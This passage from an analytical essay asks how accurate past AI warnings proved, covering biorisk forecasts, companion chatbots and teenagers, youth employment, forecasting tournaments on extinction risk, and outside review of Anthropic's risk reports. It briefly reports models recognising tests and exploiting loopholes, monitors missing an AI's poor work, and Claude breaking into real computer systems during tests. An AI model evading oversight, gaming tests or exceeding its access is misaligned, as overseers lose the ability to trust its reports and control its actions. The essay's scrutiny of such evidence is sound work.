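The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it does rule out anything close to what the virologists expected. They knew the laboratory work best, yet their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters were the most accurate, although they had predicted AI test scores less accurately than experts in the 2022 tournament.

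Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated what models know and overestimated how much that knowledge helps someone with no practical skill. A trained biologist might gain more than a novice, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial.

Nobody will be able to score the headline estimates for a long time, because a 2028 without an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.01. The experts also may not have meant their conditional figure. The forecasters in the second study answered after o3 had passed the virology test, yet their median for a similar disaster was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when they saw the trial's results. They were mostly different people answering a slightly different question, but one would still expect some sign of a fivefold increase.

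### Children and chatbots

Of the seven concerns, this is the only one on which journalists gave the clearest early warning. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, but he wrote about adults. In December 2018 the BBC tested two mental health chatbots, Wysa and Woebot, by posing as children in trouble. Neither told an apparent victim of sexual abuse to seek emergency help. A British health service trust had been recommending Wysa to young people. After the BBC's report, Woebot's makers set a minimum age of 18.

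The BBC tested chatbots that failed to recognise danger. Later, the fear was that young people would become attached to chatbots that made their problems worse. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

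Lawsuits show that the alleged harm is serious, but they do not measure how common it is. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for children, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of people of all ages use AI companions, and report that a small share of users show more loneliness and less social contact. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so this does not prove that chatbots cause loneliness.

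The BBC's warning came about five years before the first known death. Forecasting groups seem to have asked no questions about the subject in that time. A question such as "Will a family sue an AI company over a child's death by 2025?" would have been easy to score if someone had thought to ask it.

### Entry-level jobs

Economists warned for years that AI would destroy jobs, but most misjudged which workers would lose them. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They thought low-paid workers with little education were most vulnerable, but language models have proved best at the work of programmers, writers and office staff.

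In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind expected machines to take over routine legal and accounting work and asked how young professionals would learn without it. AI100's panel predicted in 2016 that AI would "replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", which still describes most of the economy. In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. By then, *The Atlantic* had asked whether AI was already one reason recent graduates were struggling to find work.

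The studies of 2026 disagree about whether this has begun.

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but sees no clear fall in the total number employed.
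- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Young people's hiring had also fallen in jobs where AI can do little.

Each study measured something different, so these results are easier to reconcile than they look. Firms can stop recruiting beginners while keeping everyone else, which would produce the French pattern and a gap like the American one. The Canadian result is a reason to consider what else changed at the same time. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back just as ChatGPT appeared.

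Summaries of the evidence differ in tone as well. The Social Science Research Council, a US research body, repeats the finding of Stanford's 2026 AI Index that disruption has moved "from prediction to reality, hitting young workers first". Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment and only "some signs" of weaker demand for beginners in some occupations, such as writing. The second description fits the three studies better, and even the American study has "no widespread displacement" in its title.

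### The international reports

The International AI Safety Reports cover most of the seven concerns, but they gave little early warning because several of the harms were already visible when they came out. The first edition was published in January 2025, after the Zelensky video and the first lawsuit against Character.AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired both full editions, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

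They are more useful as a check on other people's warnings. Bengio and colleagues distinguish harms backed by solid evidence, such as scams that use AI-generated content, from those that rest on laboratory studies or theory. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. British governments faced the same choice over asbestos but had decades to make it.

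The second edition did warn promptly of one problem. It said in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities "could go undetected before deployment". Nine months later OpenAI admitted that its monitors had mostly missed Astra's poor work. Well before February, however, researchers had reported that models recognised tests, so Bengio's team was mostly confirming an earlier warning.

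The scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these topics to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, and concentrates on risks from AI's most advanced abilities. It therefore contains little about biased decisions, the best documented of the seven harms.

### Warnings that failed or came too early

Six well-known warnings or pessimistic forecasts about AI have failed or not come true on time, so counting only the seven concerns would overstate how accurate the critics have been.

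| Warning | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | Wrong; hospitals still need more radiologists |
| Attackers will use AI within 12 months | 62% of people surveyed at a security conference, 2017 | Too early, probably by several years |
| GPT-2 could enable mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI, 2019 | Too early; later models did |
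| AI fakes will disrupt the 2024 elections | Many officials, researchers and journalists | Isolated cases; no proven effect on a result |
| AI could help many more people attempt a large biological attack within two to three years | Amodei, to the US Senate, 2023 | No known attack; help to novices unproven |
| More than a quarter of novices with AI will complete the virus tasks | Median of 77 forecasters, 2025 | Wrong; about one in twenty did |

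Two of the six warnings described something that later happened. All six are famous, so they do not show how often warnings about AI fail. No one appears to have graded all 19 examples from 2018 or DeepMind's 21 risks from 2021 the way conservationists graded their first horizon scan.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", and newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete one in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of misuse, because two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing time, and no wave of fake news followed.

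The model wasn't good enough to be much use to a propagandist. OpenAI had identified the right kinds of misuse, but it expected them from this model, about four years too early. OpenAI may have lost some credibility, because critics cited the episode for years as an example of hype whenever a laboratory expressed concern about a new system.

Fears about the 2024 elections were more widely shared. More than 60 countries held national elections that year, and misinformation topped the World Economic Forum's ranking of risks for the next two years. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they had changed the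 results.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters; some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people who wanted to mislead voters could do so cheaply without AI, by putting a false caption on a real photograph.

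Precautions may have reduced the number of fakes. Twenty technology companies promised in February 2024 to act against deceptive election content, and US regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls after the New Hampshire case. But anyone could still download free image and voice software that wasn't bound by such a promise, so the precautions probably don't explain most of the difference.

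A count of viral fakes would miss some of their effects. Smith reports that the latest AI100 panel concludes that AI has ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy. If so, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted this in 2018 and named it the "liar's dividend". During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at one of Kamala Harris's rallies was AI-generated.

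## Does a good short-term record show whose long-term warnings to trust?

We have to decide whom to believe about whether AI will cause human extinction before we can know who was right. We can, however, check how accurate people have been on questions with known answers, such as whether AI fakes decided the elections of 2024. A good short-term record is a reason to listen to someone, but so far such records favour neither the people who fear advanced AI nor those who don't. The best test so far found no significant link between people's accuracy over about three years and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100.

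### The test in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about events a few years away and about dangers up to 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts and the superforecasters disagreed most about AI.

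| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Once 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views of long-term risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero.

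This does not prove that skill is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions measure it poorly. Luck affects the scores, and several questions depended on the same developments. If luck produced three-quarters of the variation in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that researchers could distinguish from zero.

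Events since 2022 also barely help show which group's estimate is more accurate. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% implies about a 0.15% chance that AI would have caused extinction by now, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 0.02%. Humanity's survival so far is therefore only about 1.001 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

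The superforecasters' larger errors about AI progress are more relevant, though they affect only one step in the argument. As a group, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when told to assume that AGI, or AI with similarly large effects, would arrive by 2070. On the institute's later panel, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 if it comes this century. Together, these answers suggest a chance nearer 1% than 0.38%, still well below the experts' 3%.

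All these numbers may depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%, while those who answered in odds, after seeing the odds of other rare events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. An institute employee guessed that tournament participants were less suggestible, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

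While waiting for outcomes, the institute also checked how well participants predicted each other's estimates. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This group's forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them embarrassingly wrong soon.

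That may be right, but someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Predicting other people's answers mainly tests whether someone knows the majority view, which may be wrong. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the institute can then compare forecasters' long-term views with their accuracy over about eight years.

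### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

Participants in the tournament debated for four months and could earn money for arguing persuasively, but few changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute's research director discusses the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

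Karger thinks the study ruled out the possibility that the two sides disagreed because they had never properly engaged with each other. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood the opposing arguments, yet their estimates hardly converged.

Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much either. Participants said how they would revise their estimates after learning the answers to questions that would be settled by 2030. On average, the answer to the most useful question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they thought a "yes" had only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect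 the answer to change their estimate much.

Karger attributes most of the disagreement to longer-run expectations and general views of how the world works. People in the earlier tournament who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. They may think that societies are fragile or that governments respond badly to new dangers, and evidence about AI alone would not change those views.

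The two sides still agreed more on other questions than on the headline one. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. This set includes disasters that kill half of humanity, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years. But much of the dispute seems to be about timing. A sceptic of this kind has reason to support research on AI safety, but less reason to see it as urgent.

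### Other reasons to trust a source

Supporters of superforecasters argue that good judgement carries over from one subject to another. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) supports this argument with the US government tournament in which superforecasters appeared to beat intelligence analysts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also sees some evidence that skill extends across topics. Whether AI could kill everyone also depends partly on war, politics and how people respond to threats, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects.

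Organisers of forecasting tournaments write questions that will have clear answers within a short time. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real problems are much messier. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions where they soon learned whether they were right, which they cannot do with a forecast for 2100.

Specialists can reply that AI offers generalists few precedents for estimating how often such disasters happen. Specialists' forecasts in 2022 underestimated AI progress, but by less than superforecasters' did. But people who know how a technology works may not know what others will do with it, as the virologists' forecasts about novices showed.

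Staff at AI companies see new models months before outsiders do, but this helps them mostly with near-term predictions, such as Hassabis's about the Millennium problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The researcher bases this worry on an argument about what happens as models become more capable, which outsiders can assess too.

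People can check a causal argument without trusting the person who makes it. Scientists could check the Charney group's estimate of global warming this way, but the steps in arguments about AI are much harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of how people might lose control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers.

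Small disagreements about each step toward a catastrophe can produce very different estimates of its probability. If the catastrophe requires five steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance will put the total at 33%, while someone who gives each 60% will put it at 8%. Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a danger look too unlikely, because the same catastrophe might happen in some other way.

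Independence matters because a source with something to gain may give the same message whatever the truth is. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring assessment 95% of the time if its model were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. A reassurance would then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to about 9%, while a warning would raise it to about 31%, because the company would rarely issue one if its model were safe.

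Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Saying that a model is dangerously powerful advertises its power, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an argument about Anthropic's motives. A critic, Nathan Calvin, listed decisions that seemed to put growth before safety, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

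Actions that require personal sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements, but a sincere person can still be wrong. People who warn about AI for a living also have a stake, since their funding and reputation depend partly on the danger being real. People with no such stake usually have little access to the evidence.

### Who chooses to work on AI safety?

Even when an organisation's staff have no money at stake, they may agree because people with similar views chose to join. People who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety, and people who expect it to go well are more likely to help build it.

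Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates are worried about AI, and that half of them go into AI safety, along with 2% of the rest. The field then has 100 worried members and 16 others, so 86% of its members are worried, even though only 20% of the graduates were and nobody has learned anything new. The same selection effect applies to confidence among the staff of AI companies, and it may be stronger there, because employees who become worried can resign and leave their more confident colleagues behind.

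Some worried people join AI companies hoping to make them more careful, so the division isn't complete. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the forefront raises standards for its competitors.

Selection probably affected the 2022 tournament as well. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the worried experts were more willing to stay, their 3% median is higher than a representative group would have given. But selection in the tournament can't fully explain experts' concern, because the median chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which went to a much broader group of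 AI researchers. Only about 15% of those invited replied, so selection may have affected that survey too.

A warning is better evidence when it comes from someone who has changed their mind, because their earlier beliefs can't explain it. Geoffrey Hinton once thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 years away, but he changed his mind and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. However, his forecast about radiologists shows that he can be badly wrong about dates.

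### The Cassandra coefficient

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed a checklist for deciding which warnings to take seriously. They called it the "Cassandra coefficient", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. For the book, they studied people who had foreseen disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the rise of Islamic State, but had been ignored. Both had worked for the White House National Security Council, and Clarke had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001.

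As The Washington Times (2017) explains, the coefficient has four parts:

- The warning. People find it harder to accept a danger that is complex or has never occurred before.
- The decision-makers. They may have other priorities, or may have to admit a mistake if they act.
- The person giving the warning. Clarke and Eddy look for a recognised expert who relies on data.
- The critics. Clarke told Big Think, a video site, that it matters both what they said and what they left out.

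IBM counts 24 factors in all, each of which the user rates as high, medium, low or absent.

Clarke and Eddy then applied the method to people warning of future disasters, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI, the journalist Laurie Garrett on pandemics and the climate scientist James Hansen on rising seas. Garrett's warning came true within three years. The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* reports that Hansen thought seas might rise by 5 to 9 metres in as little as 50 years. Nobody can grade that warning for decades, and Yudkowsky's is also unresolved.

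The coefficient's main weakness is that Clarke and Eddy built it from warnings that had already proved right. If critics had mocked nine in ten of the correct warnings, mockery would be a sign that a warning was correct only if they had mocked a smaller share of the wrong ones. Clarke and Eddy also used 24 factors and fewer than ten past disasters, so many other checklists would have fitted their cases equally well. Some of the factors, such as a leader's reluctance to admit a mistake, help explain why people ignored a warning but don't show whether it was true.

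Clarke has offered a simpler test. According to MIT News, he said that people with a sound warning ask other experts to prove them wrong, and the experts can't. This test would expose some cranks, but it doesn't work well for warnings about the distant future, which nobody can yet disprove.

The method is also hard to apply consistently. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog, used it to score the early warnings about the financier Bernard Madoff, whose fraud was one of the book's cases. The scores would have given those warnings fairly low priority, though the blogger expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of the ratings. In a better test, people would score a mix of true and false alarms, such as those Lawless collected in the 1970s, without knowing the outcomes.

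### What can outsiders confirm about a company's models?

The company that builds a model usually has the best evidence about it and the strongest reason to reassure people. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the previous six months. One risk it assesses is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but conceded that its models might have hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believed.

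METR's reviewers broadly agreed with the rating but not with the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance will therefore weaken as models become more capable.

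METR based this October review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An outsider can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether AI could automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared later.

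Someone who sees both the public and private versions of a report can also compare them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under double and admitted that the true figure might be higher.

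It is much harder to confirm that a company has found everything that matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set it had missed, which contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR could not have discovered the omission by reading a report, because Anthropic itself had not known about it.

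METR has since gained more access. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. The public has gained less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was low.

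Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a company could not audit it.

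Despite these ties, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But it accepted the company's overall conclusion in each of these risk reviews, as it had in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR may have agreed because the risk really was low or because it was a lenient reviewer.

### When several sources agree

METR's October review was only partly independent confirmation of Anthropic's view, because METR relied on evidence that Anthropic had chosen and described. Warnings can also rely on shared evidence, and this can greatly reduce how much they confirm one another.

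Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and two sources each warn of 60% of real dangers and 15% of unreal ones. Each source's warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 4, so the first warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. The effect of the second warning depends on where it came from.

| Second warning | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first | 4 to 9 | 31% |
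| Has a 50% chance of being a copy | 5.6 to 9 | 38% |
| Independent of the first | 16 to 9 | 64% |

In the middle row, the second source copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. Once the first source has issued a warning, the second will also issue one 80% of the time if the danger is real and 57.5% of the time if it isn't. The second warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which means even moderate copying removes most of the value of a second opinion.

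Experts on AI risk often read the same papers and attend the same meetings. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%. Any participants who started from that figure were not giving wholly independent opinions. When two laboratories find deceptive behaviour in different models using different methods, their results are much closer to independent, even if their researchers know each other.

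Agreement among people who offer reassurance needs the same scrutiny. If several companies use similar tests and their models can recognise those tests, all of them could wrongly conclude that their models are safe.
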